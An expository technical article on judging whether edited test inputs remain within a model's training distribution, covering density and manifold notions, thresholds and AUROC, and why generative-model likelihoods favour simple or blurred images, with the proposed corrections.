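# Measuring whether edited test inputs remain within the training distribution

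## Edited inputs, the training distribution and scores of naturalness

An edited input is a test input made by changing part of a real one, usually to alter a single feature. Machine-learning researchers use edited inputs to find out which features a trained model relies on to decide its answer. But if the edit also makes the input unlike anything in the training data, the model's response may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Naturalness scores are meant to detect this problem by measuring, in different ways, how well an input fits the distribution that the training examples came from.

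*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from IMDb, a collection of film reviews. The original reviewer finds the premise promising and the gags copious, but complains that the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the edited version, the premise is perfect, the gags are hilarious, and the film "creates a deep connection with the audience". The edit changes the correct label from negative to positive but keeps the subject and much of the phrasing. Running both versions through a sentiment classifier is meant to test whether its output depends on the words that carry the opinion. If the output stays negative, the classifier may have learnt a shortcut, such as relying on a phrase common in negative reviews, or it may have failed because the new wording is unlike anything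 in its training data.

A well-known edited image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made it to test whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, gave the ordinary cat picture a 71.1% probability of being a tabby and the hybrid a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. Across 1,280 such hybrids, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, whereas people chose the shape 95.9% of the time.

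Geirhos and colleagues chose this design with naturalness in mind. They had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did badly, but they noted that networks cope poorly with any large change in image statistics. The hybrids were meant to look more like photographs. Later work casts doubt on how far they succeeded. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let ImageNet classifiers choose among all their labels and found that the answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Three answers in four matched neither cue, and the headline percentages describe only the remaining quarter. The style transfer also painted texture over the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking out this background texture raises the models' shape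 scores, so this side effect of the editing had affected the result.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did not use the hybrids. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces finely enough to destroy local shape, it kept 28%. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. But shuffled grids don't look like ordinary photographs, and some of the lost accuracy may come from that unfamiliarity. The test they criticise is open to the same doubt.

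It isn't obvious why it matters that an edited input is out of distribution. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) starts from a point made by Hooker and colleagues: when accuracy drops on such an input, nobody can tell whether the drop was caused by the missing information or by the input being out of distribution. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak, because there is no ambiguity for one fixed model. The experimenter replaced some features and the output changed. A model for which the same input was in distribution would be a different model.

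Their own argument is that the training data may not determine a model's output on an edited input. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of single words, and then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank token. Every such test gives the model the same input, the blank token alone, which never occurred in the sentiment data. The model could not have learnt an answer from that data, so its output depends largely on random starting weights and design choices and is poor evidence of what it learnt.

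One way to avoid the risk is to use existing inputs instead of edited ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) warns that unconstrained rewriting by a language model often drifts from the natural data, and instead uses dataset questions that differ from the original in few recorded features. However, these questions can still differ from the original in several features at once, which makes it harder to isolate a single cue.

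### Density, support and the data manifold

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the model's training examples. The term is ambiguous for a model trained in stages. Hase and colleagues take the fine-tuning data as the standard for a fine-tuned model, though the earlier and broader training also shaped the model. The support of the distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Its density at a point is the probability per unit of volume around that point. Text is discrete, so each string has a probability rather than a density.

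The data manifold is the lower-dimensional region of input space near which real data lie. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) motivate the idea with a thought experiment in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Setting every pixel at random will never, in practice, produce a natural image, but one can deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image. Natural images are thus sparse in the space of all pixel patterns but smoothly connected to their neighbours. If they lay exactly on the manifold, which would have zero volume in pixel space, they would have no density in the usual sense, and density would have to be measured along the manifold. Under a looser version of the hypothesis, most of the probability need only be concentrated around the manifold.

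A small example, in which inputs are points in a plane, shows how these notions differ. Half of the training points are spread evenly along the horizontal axis between 3 and 4. The other half lie on the same axis between 0 and 1, with 98% of them spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the other 2% spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

| Point | In the support? | Density along the axis | Distance to the support |
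|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0) | yes | 0.98 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0) | yes | 0.02 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | no | 0 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.1) | no | none (off the axis) | 0.1 |

The point (0.75, 0) is a legitimate but uncommon input, with about a fiftieth of the density of (0.25, 0). A density score would rank it well below (0.25, 0), while a distance score would treat the two alike. The point (2, 0) lies on the same line as all the data, but in the gap between the clusters, where there is no training data. It is also close to the mean of the training points, which is 1.88, so being near the mean doesn't show that an input is within the training distribution. A score that captured only the fact that the data lie on a line would accept (2, 0) and reject (0.25, 0.1), although (0.25, 0.1) is ten times closer to real data.

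Image collections seem to have such gaps. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) observe in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that a handwritten 2 can probably be morphed into another through a series of 2s, whereas a morph from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. As evidence, they found that on four of five image collections, training a separate generative model for each class gave better samples than training one model with the same computing budget. The exception was CIFAR-100, which has few pictures per class. An edit that moves an image partway from one class towards another, as with the elephant-skinned cat, could put the image in such a gap.

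Researchers who edit images to explain a classifier often require the edited images to stay on the data manifold. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that deep networks behave very unpredictably on out-of-distribution inputs. It treats an edit that leaves the manifold and flips the classifier's answer as an adversarial example, which fools the model but explains nothing about its normal decisions.

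An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it was drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. Taken literally, this definition covers every edited input, because an editor produced it, even when the result is a review that any film-goer might have written. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an input from a low-density region of the training distribution is an outlier but need not signal a change of distribution. High density doesn't guarantee that an input is normal either, since nearly all samples fall in a typical set that can exclude the most probable inputs. The useful question about an edited input is whether the training distribution could plausibly have produced it, and none of these properties is enough to settle that on its own.

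### Rare combinations and editing artefacts

A rare combination is an input whose parts are all ordinary but seldom occur together in training. Gardner and colleagues cite an example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The word "cat" almost never appears in pairs where one sentence does follow, so an editor who writes such a pair about a cat creates a rare combination, even if the English is ordinary. An editing artefact is an unintended trace of the editing process, such as a seam, a blur or a repeated phrase.

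Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, found a way to separate the effect of editing traces from that of mismatched backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class (Mixed-Same) or of a random class (Mixed-Rand). Both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting, but only Mixed-Rand systematically breaks the link between object and background. A pre-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand.

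Of the 19.9 points lost between the first and last figures, 6.0 can be attributed to mismatched backgrounds. Comparing those two figures without the control would attribute the whole loss to the mismatch. The other 13.9 points were lost while the object and background still matched in class, which could be due to rough edges, remnants of the old background, or the loss of the object's original scene.

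Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used a scale instead of the two-way contrast. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes, and accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest to the most distant pairings across 35 models. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 composites, for discontinuities at the pasted edge, so seams alone cannot explain it. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate unrelatedness from the visual fit between a particular object and a particular scene.

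A naturalness score is a single number for the whole input, and either traces of the editing procedure or a rare combination of features can lower it. To separate the two, testers can use the control that Xiao and colleagues used for accuracy, which is to apply the same editing procedure without changing the cue, and score the result. It is harder to decide whether to discard rare combinations at all, since many tests are designed to create them.

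### Reference data and the scoring model

Nobody has direct access to the training distribution, and for many models outsiders do not have the training data either. A naturalness score therefore depends on reference data, a sample of real inputs that stands in for the training distribution, and on a scoring model, which assigns each input a number and need not be the model under test.

In *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022) generated edited film and business reviews and judged their fluency by perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average negative log-probability per token (lower means more predictable text). They did so because edits should come from a distribution of inputs that the tested model is likely to receive in use. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, which was trained on general web text, but the sentiment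 classifier they tried to improve was an n-gram model, which uses short sequences of words. Low perplexity shows that a passage is predictable for GPT-2, but its relevance to the n-gram model depends on how closely that model's reviews resemble GPT-2's web pages.

Fine-tuning the scoring model on the tested model's training data makes the two models' training distributions more similar. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) computed perplexities with a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same dataset as the RoBERTa classifier. The two models still differed in their pretraining and their task.

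A tester can also use the model under test as the scoring model, which removes the mismatch but creates another problem. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with great confidence, because its training never required it to represent the other features that distinguish an aeroplane.

### From a score to a verdict

The simplest test uses a score s(x) that is higher for more natural inputs, and declares x out-of-distribution if s(x) is below a threshold γ. The value of γ has no meaning on its own, so testers can set it by percentile. For example, they can score 1,000 real reviews and use the 50th lowest score as γ. An edited review that scores below γ is less natural, by this measure, than about 95% of real ones. About 5% of real reviews also score below γ, so a batch of 200 unedited reviews would produce about ten false alarms.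 The 1,000 reviews must not come from the scoring model's training data, which the model may have fitted so closely that new text looks unnatural by comparison.

Real inputs vary a good deal in their scores, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for this. Suppose the score is average log-probability per token and the threshold is −4.0. A slangy review of an obscure film falls from −4.2 to −4.3 after the edit and fails, but the original failed too. A plain review falls from −2.8 to −3.7 and passes. The paired difference, s(edited) − s(original), is −0.1 for the slangy review and −0.9 for the plain one, so it identifies the second edit as the damaging one. It doesn't show that the slangy original was already unusual, so the two measures work best together.

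An edited input can also be paired with another edited input instead of the untouched original. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) matches Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that share the same cut-out object at the same position and scale. It does this to study how classifiers use backgrounds, but the same pairing would also remove much of the effect of cut-and-paste damage on the difference in naturalness scores.

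Researchers usually judge a score over a whole group of inputs by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Suppose five real inputs score 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4, and five edited inputs score 9, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each edited input with each real one gives 25 pairs.

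| Edited input's score | Real inputs that score higher | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 10, 8, 7 | 3 |
| 3 | all five | 5 |
| 2 | all five | 5 |
| 1 | all five | 5 |

Of the 25 pairs, 19 are correct, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. A tied pair would count as half. The calculation uses no threshold. An AUROC of 1 means that every edited input scored below every real one, and guessing would give 0.5.

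An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank edited inputs as more natural than real ones. If the edited inputs had scored 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3 against real scores of 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the real input would have scored higher in only 4 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.16. The score would separate the groups in the wrong direction, and a tester who trusted it would keep the edits and throw out real data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.196 on sentence pairs to which a program had added "and true is true" five times, and 0.045 on a set built by swapping in antonyms.

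AUROC values near 0.5 are harder to interpret, because either the edits are natural or the score does not detect what is wrong with them. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers made small changes to IMDb reviews to reverse their sentiment. Perplexity separated the edited reviews from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.535. A simple word-based classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached 0.775, so the groups differed in ways that perplexity did not detect.

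An average over pairs can also hide a minority of bad edits. If nine edits in ten are indistinguishable from real inputs and the tenth scores below every real input, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. This is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though a tenth of the test set is bad.

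## Likelihood under a generative model, and outliers that score high

The most direct naturalness score is an input's likelihood under a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. To check an edited photograph, a tester trains such a model on the reference data and compares the photograph's likelihood with those of real photographs.

The idea is older than modern image generators. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) considered industrial uses of neural networks, such as monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Companies hesitated to adopt these networks because nobody could show that their outputs would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error and proposed a way to measure each input's novelty.

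Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describe the version of this method that later researchers took up. One fits a density model to the training inputs and makes no prediction where the density is low, because the classifier probably saw too few examples there to learn a reliable answer. Edited inputs raise a similar concern, and the method needs no labels or examples of bad edits. A density must also integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so if training raises it around the training examples, it has to fall elsewhere. Kamkari, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox*, notes that one would reasonably expect unfamiliar inputs to have low density.

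Researchers still use the score. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) include it among their methods for detecting unusual recordings of brain activity, assuming that the model gives higher density to in-distribution data.

### How each kind of model yields a likelihood

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts an image one value at a time. By the chain rule of probability, the likelihood of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

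p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_D | x₁, …, x_D₋₁)

Suppose an image is a strip of four pixels, each black or white. The model gives the first pixel an equal chance of being black or white, and each later pixel a 90% chance of matching the one to its left. An all-black strip has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645. If only the third pixel is white, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. Changing that pixel to black therefore multiplies the likelihood by 81. Most language models also compute the likelihood of a text by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

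A normalizing flow, such as Glow, is a reversible network f that turns each input x into a point z with the same number of dimensions. Training adjusts f so that the resulting points follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the input:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The first term is the log-density of z under the Gaussian. In the second, J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands a small volume around x. For example, suppose f(x) = 10x in one dimension. Then f maps the input 0.02 to 0.2, where the Gaussian density is 0.391. Since f spreads inputs ten times further apart, they are ten times denser before the mapping, so the density at 0.02 is 3.91 (a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1).

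A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an input from a hidden code z. Its exact likelihood is an average over every possible code, which takes too long to compute. A VAE therefore includes a second network, the encoder, which proposes codes that could have produced x. The encoder's distribution q(z | x) gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is the average log-probability of x given the proposed codes, so it is high when those codes reconstruct x well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of proposed codes is from the model's default distribution. The gap between the bound and the true likelihood varies between inputs, so ranking images by the bound can give a slightly different order than ranking them by the true likelihood.

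A diffusion model learns to remove noise that a fixed process adds to images gradually, from time 0 (a clean image) to time T (almost pure noise). In doing so it learns the gradient ∇log p_t(x), which is the direction in which the density of noisy images at time t rises fastest. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, set out the standard way to get a likelihood from this gradient, the probability-flow equation:

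dx/dt = a(t)x − ½ b(t)² ∇log p_t(x)

The functions a and b come from the noising process. The equation has no random term, so it carries each clean image to one particular noise pattern and can be run backwards, much like a normalizing flow with infinitely many small layers. If v stands for the right-hand side, the log-likelihood is:

log p₀(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ div v dt

The integral runs from 0 to T, and div v, the divergence, is the rate at which neighbouring points spread apart. It corresponds to the determinant in a normalizing flow. In practice, a computer follows the path in finite steps, and Bomatter and Gouk used 100 for a closely related type of model. Most diffusion models instead generate images with a random sampler, whose distribution differs slightly. For that sampler, researchers usually compute only a lower bound on the likelihood.

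There is no practical way to compute a likelihood with generative adversarial networks, another common kind of image generator, so Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their tests.

### Bits per dimension

Likelihoods of whole images are extremely small numbers, so researchers usually convert them to bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

Lower values mean higher likelihood. The all-black strip totals 1.46 bits, or 0.36 per dimension, and the strip with one white pixel totals 7.80 bits, or 1.95 per dimension.

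Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, explain that a compression program built on a model can store an input of probability p(x) in about −log₂ p(x) bits. A 32×32 colour image has three colour values per pixel, so D = 3,072. At 3.464 bits per dimension, the total is 3.464 × 3,072 ≈ 10,641 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for the uncompressed image at 8 bits per value.

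Small differences on this scale correspond to very large differences in likelihood. For an image of this size, a difference of one bit per dimension changes the likelihood by a factor of 2³⁰⁷².

Likelihood corresponds less closely to file size when a model yields densities rather than probabilities. Pixel values are whole numbers, and a continuous model could reach a very high density by concentrating on them. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore added random noise to the pixels during training to bring the densities closer to probabilities. A density above 1 still gives a negative number of bits, which cannot be the length of a file.

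### House numbers and handwritten digits

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested the assumption behind the score. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of subjects such as dogs, horses and trucks, and computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. They also trained it on Fashion-MNIST's small grey pictures of clothing and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. In both cases, the unfamiliar images had higher likelihood than test images from the model's own dataset, and even than its training images. The same happened with PixelCNN and VAEs. Zhang and colleagues later published PixelCNN figures that closely match this pattern.

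| Model | Training images | Bits per dimension, test images of the same kind | Bits per dimension, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| PixelCNN | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 2.13 (SVHN) |
| PixelCNN | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 1.50 (MNIST) |

The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so the result did not come from a few unusual images. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference, and stopping training earlier would not have helped either. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow on SVHN itself. It needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers, and the Glow trained on animals and vehicles needed only 16% more.

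The effect runs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood than house numbers, as a tester would want. Not every unfamiliar dataset scores high, either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of celebrities' faces lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images (3.33 bits per dimension against 3.12).

Yet these models never generate the images to which they assign such high likelihoods. Kamkari points out that a model trained on Fashion-MNIST produces pictures of clothes and nothing like a digit. This is possible because the chance of generating an image from a region depends on the region's volume as well as its density. Based on Glow's averages, a house number has about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a CIFAR-10 photograph. But in 3,072 dimensions, a region's volume shrinks very quickly as the region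 narrows. If the density were constant within each region, and the region of house numbers were 0.47 times as wide as the region of photographs in every direction, its smaller volume would cancel the density advantage. If it were another 1% narrower in each direction, the model would produce fewer than one house number for every ten trillion photographs.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, dispute how general the failure is. They found it mainly in models built from convolutions or from the restricted layers used in Glow. A single Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, including all the correlations between pixels, separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0. Two masked autoregressive flows, which use ordinary fully connected layers, did the same.

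The results for clothing and digits were less encouraging. The Gaussian scored 0.865 and the smaller masked autoregressive flow 0.918, but the larger flow, with about thirty times as many parameters, scored only 0.735. Another flexible flow scored 0.5, no better than guessing. A model that fits the training distribution better can therefore be worse at detecting outliers.

The Gaussian succeeds with house numbers but is still an unreliable check on edits. Its density is highest at the average training image, which looks like a grey blur, so blending any photograph with that image raises the photograph's likelihood.

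Researchers have since offered several explanations and corrections, but the problem remains. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still starts from the observation that flows often give outliers unexpectedly high likelihoods.

### Cartoons, blurred faces and sketches

SVHN house numbers are whole photographs from another collection, whereas an edited input usually keeps most of a real photograph. A tester therefore has more use for knowing how an edit changes the likelihood of a single image. Nalisnick and colleagues tested one such change by moving all pixel values closer to mid-grey, which lowers the contrast. This raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a uniform grey square took only 0.589 bits per dimension, far less than any collection of real photographs they tried, while random noise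 took 15.773.

Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest densities. Their search begins like ordinary image generation, with the model gradually removing noise from a random starting point. At a chosen stage, while the image is still partly noise, they stop adding randomness and move toward the most probable clean image given the noisy one. Finding that image exactly would be far too slow, since each step for a 256×256 picture would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one, so they used an approximation that is exact only for Gaussian data.

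Even with the approximation, the search found images with much higher likelihood than ordinary generation produced. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary completions of the same partly denoised image had a higher likelihood than the search's result, at any of the noise levels tested. For a model of 256×256 photographs of faces, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood. The search found images averaging −2.58 or −4.01, depending on when it took over from ordinary sampling.

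When the search took over early, with a lot of noise left, it produced blank pictures. At moderate noise levels it produced cartoons with flat colours and simple outlines, and at low levels it produced blurry images. The training collections contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion, which works on compressed versions of images instead of pixels, behaved similarly. As with the house numbers, ordinary sampling never returned such pictures in practice.

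They then ran an experiment that resembles a test with edited inputs. They took 192 face photographs that the model had not seen in training and blurred each at six strengths, giving 1,344 images including the originals. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Images that could be compressed to smaller files also tended to have higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%.

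That last figure probably exaggerates the relationship for ordinary photographs. Most of the 1,344 images were blurred copies, and blurring reduces file size by removing detail, so the experiment created much of the variation in both quantities. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, avoided this by using unedited CIFAR-10 test images. They ranked the images by each model's density and by compressed file size, then measured the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.76 for a diffusion model, 0.73 for the autoregressive model iGPT and 0.90 for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. For all three models, the images with the smallest files tended to have the highest density.

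Lu and colleagues also trained models on a single image, the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest density. These models ranked the test images in a similar order to models trained on all 50,000 training images, with correlations of at least 0.94 for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow. The ranking therefore seems to depend little on the training data, which is a problem for anyone who uses likelihood to measure fit to a particular training distribution. However, the ranking from DINOv2, a network that learns to represent images rather than generate them, was almost unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10 images.

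Drawings give the same result at higher resolution. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) computed average negative log-likelihoods, where lower again means more likely, using DenseFlow, a flow that had the best likelihoods on ImageNet at the time. Real photographs averaged 3.4, while artistic renditions of objects averaged 2.5 and sketches 1.2, even though ImageNet seldom contains either. They also generated images designed to be unusual for their class, as judged by a classifier's embeddings. These averaged 2.8, so they too were more likely under DenseFlow than the real photographs.

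### Edits that raise the score

Many edits used to test classifiers remove something, such as by blurring a background or covering an object with a plain patch, to see whether the classifier relied on it. The evidence from blurred faces suggests that such edits will often raise the likelihood, even when the result looks nothing like a training photograph. Karczewski and colleagues cite Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2024), who inserted a grey patch into an image and found that a flow assigned it a higher likelihood than the original.

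Suppose a tester rejects any image that needs more than 4.0 bits per dimension, a limit that 95% of real photographs meet. A real photograph of a dog in long grass needs 4.2 because the grass is full of fine detail, so the tester rejects it. The tester then replaces the grass with a smooth green fill to find out whether the classifier relied on the grass. The edited image needs only 2.9, so the tester accepts it, although no training photograph shows a dog on a flat green background.

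Comparing each edited image with its original does not solve this. In the example, the edited image scores better than the original by 1.3 bits per dimension. When most edited images score better than their originals, it is more likely that the edit removed detail than that it made the pictures more natural.

The bias also distorts comparisons between kinds of edit. Burgert and colleagues, for instance, smoothed away texture in one test and shuffled pieces of the image in another. Smoothing would probably raise the likelihood, while shuffling would probably lower it by creating new edges where the pieces meet. A tester who used likelihood to judge which test was fairer to the classifier would tend to favour the smoothed images, regardless of which kind the classifier was better prepared for.

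A poor likelihood is somewhat more informative than a good one. An edit that leaves speckle or random noise will correctly worsen the score, judging by the very high figure for pure noise. But real photographs with much fine detail also score poorly, so the paired difference still matters.

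## Why unnatural inputs receive high likelihood, and the corrections proposed

Blurring a photograph or replacing its background with a flat colour often raises its likelihood. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, most of which suggest a way to correct the score. The explanations differ on whether the problem comes from imperfect models or from the score itself. This matters to testers because better models will eventually make likelihood a sound measure of naturalness if the models are at fault, but if the score is at fault, even a perfect model of the training distribution would accept some unnatural inputs.

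### Entropy and the complexity correction

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, consider the average log-likelihood of test images from a distribution q under a model with density p. The entropy of q, H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)], measures how spread out q is. Adding and subtracting log q(x) inside the average gives:

E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

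The divergence KL(q ‖ p) is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they become more different, so it lowers the average for unfamiliar images, as a tester would want. The entropy term doesn't depend on the model. It makes the average higher for images from a narrow, simple distribution, and this effect can outweigh the divergence.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the training distribution be N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model p match it exactly. With natural logarithms, the quantities (in nats) are:

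| Test inputs q | H(q) | KL(q ‖ p) | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), same as training | 1.42 | 0 | −1.42 |
| N(0, 0.25), half as wide | 0.73 | 0.32 | −1.04 |

The narrower inputs come from the wrong distribution, yet they score higher on average and in about 70% of pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.30. With 3,072 independent values of this kind, as many as in a small colour image, the average gap grows from 0.375 to 1,152 nats. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, then guarantees that the narrower input scores higher in more than 99.8% of pairs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use the same inequality to argue that a failure on average can become a failure on almost every image.

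This would explain why the anomaly occurs in only one direction, since photographs of animals and vehicles are more varied than pictures of house numbers. But entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and they did not measure how much of the anomaly entropy explains.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images in larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew. Across twelve datasets, likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger with the images' compressed size. For detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution, Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083. PNG file size, which involves no training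 on CIFAR-10, did almost equally badly, with an AUROC of 0.077.

Their correction is to subtract the compressed size, L(x), from the model's own code length, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

A higher S means a more unusual image. Compressing an image to B bits corresponds to giving it a probability of 2⁻ᴮ, so the compressor acts as a general-purpose model, and S compares the trained model with it. S is positive when the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the model trained on the reference data.

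In the earlier example of the dog in long grass, the photograph went from 4.2 to 2.9 bits per dimension when a tester replaced the grass with a smooth green fill. If a compressor needs 5.0 bits per dimension for the original and 3.1 for the edited version, S rises from −0.8 to −0.2, so the edited photograph now counts as more unusual than the original.

The correction raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 when it used the FLIF compressor. It helped less with photographs about as complex as the training images. On CIFAR-100, which has some of the same kinds of subject as CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. For a Glow trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

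### Local pixel statistics and likelihood ratios

Entropy accounts for the advantage of simple images, but not for the model's failure to offset it with a large enough divergence. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason inside the flows. Models such as Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of its input values unchanged and uses them to transform the others:

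y = (x + t) × exp(s)

A small network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged values. Each transformed value y adds its s to the log-likelihood through the determinant in the change-of-variables formula. But a large s also pushes y away from zero, which lowers its Gaussian density, so a large s raises the likelihood only where −t accurately predicts the original value x.

In a smooth area, the prediction might be off by 0.01. Setting s to log 50 ≈ 3.91 scales that error up to 0.5, and the pixel contributes −1.04 + 3.91 = 2.87 nats. In long grass, the error might be 0.2. Setting s to log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 scales it up to 0.5 as well, but the pixel contributes −0.13 nats, three fewer than the more predictable pixel, regardless of what the picture shows.

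In common flows, the pixels a layer leaves unchanged form a checkerboard, so the network can predict the remaining pixels from their immediate neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on clothing could easily do this for handwritten digits too. They then made each layer predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted badly, but later layers reproduced the hidden halves of digits almost perfectly. This was possible because the first layer had encoded information about one half in the other, and the next layer decoded it. A network that had seen only clothing could not have inferred one half of a digit from the other.

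To block both shortcuts, they forced the small networks to pass information through a narrow layer of 50 or even 10 values. A flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrities' faces, although house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the architecture changed the ranking. It also shows that entropy cannot be the whole explanation, since the datasets' entropy stayed the same.

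The flows had the capacity to tell datasets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training them to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. Ordinary training doesn't lead to such a solution. Many different densities fit the training images equally well, and the architecture largely determines which one training produces.

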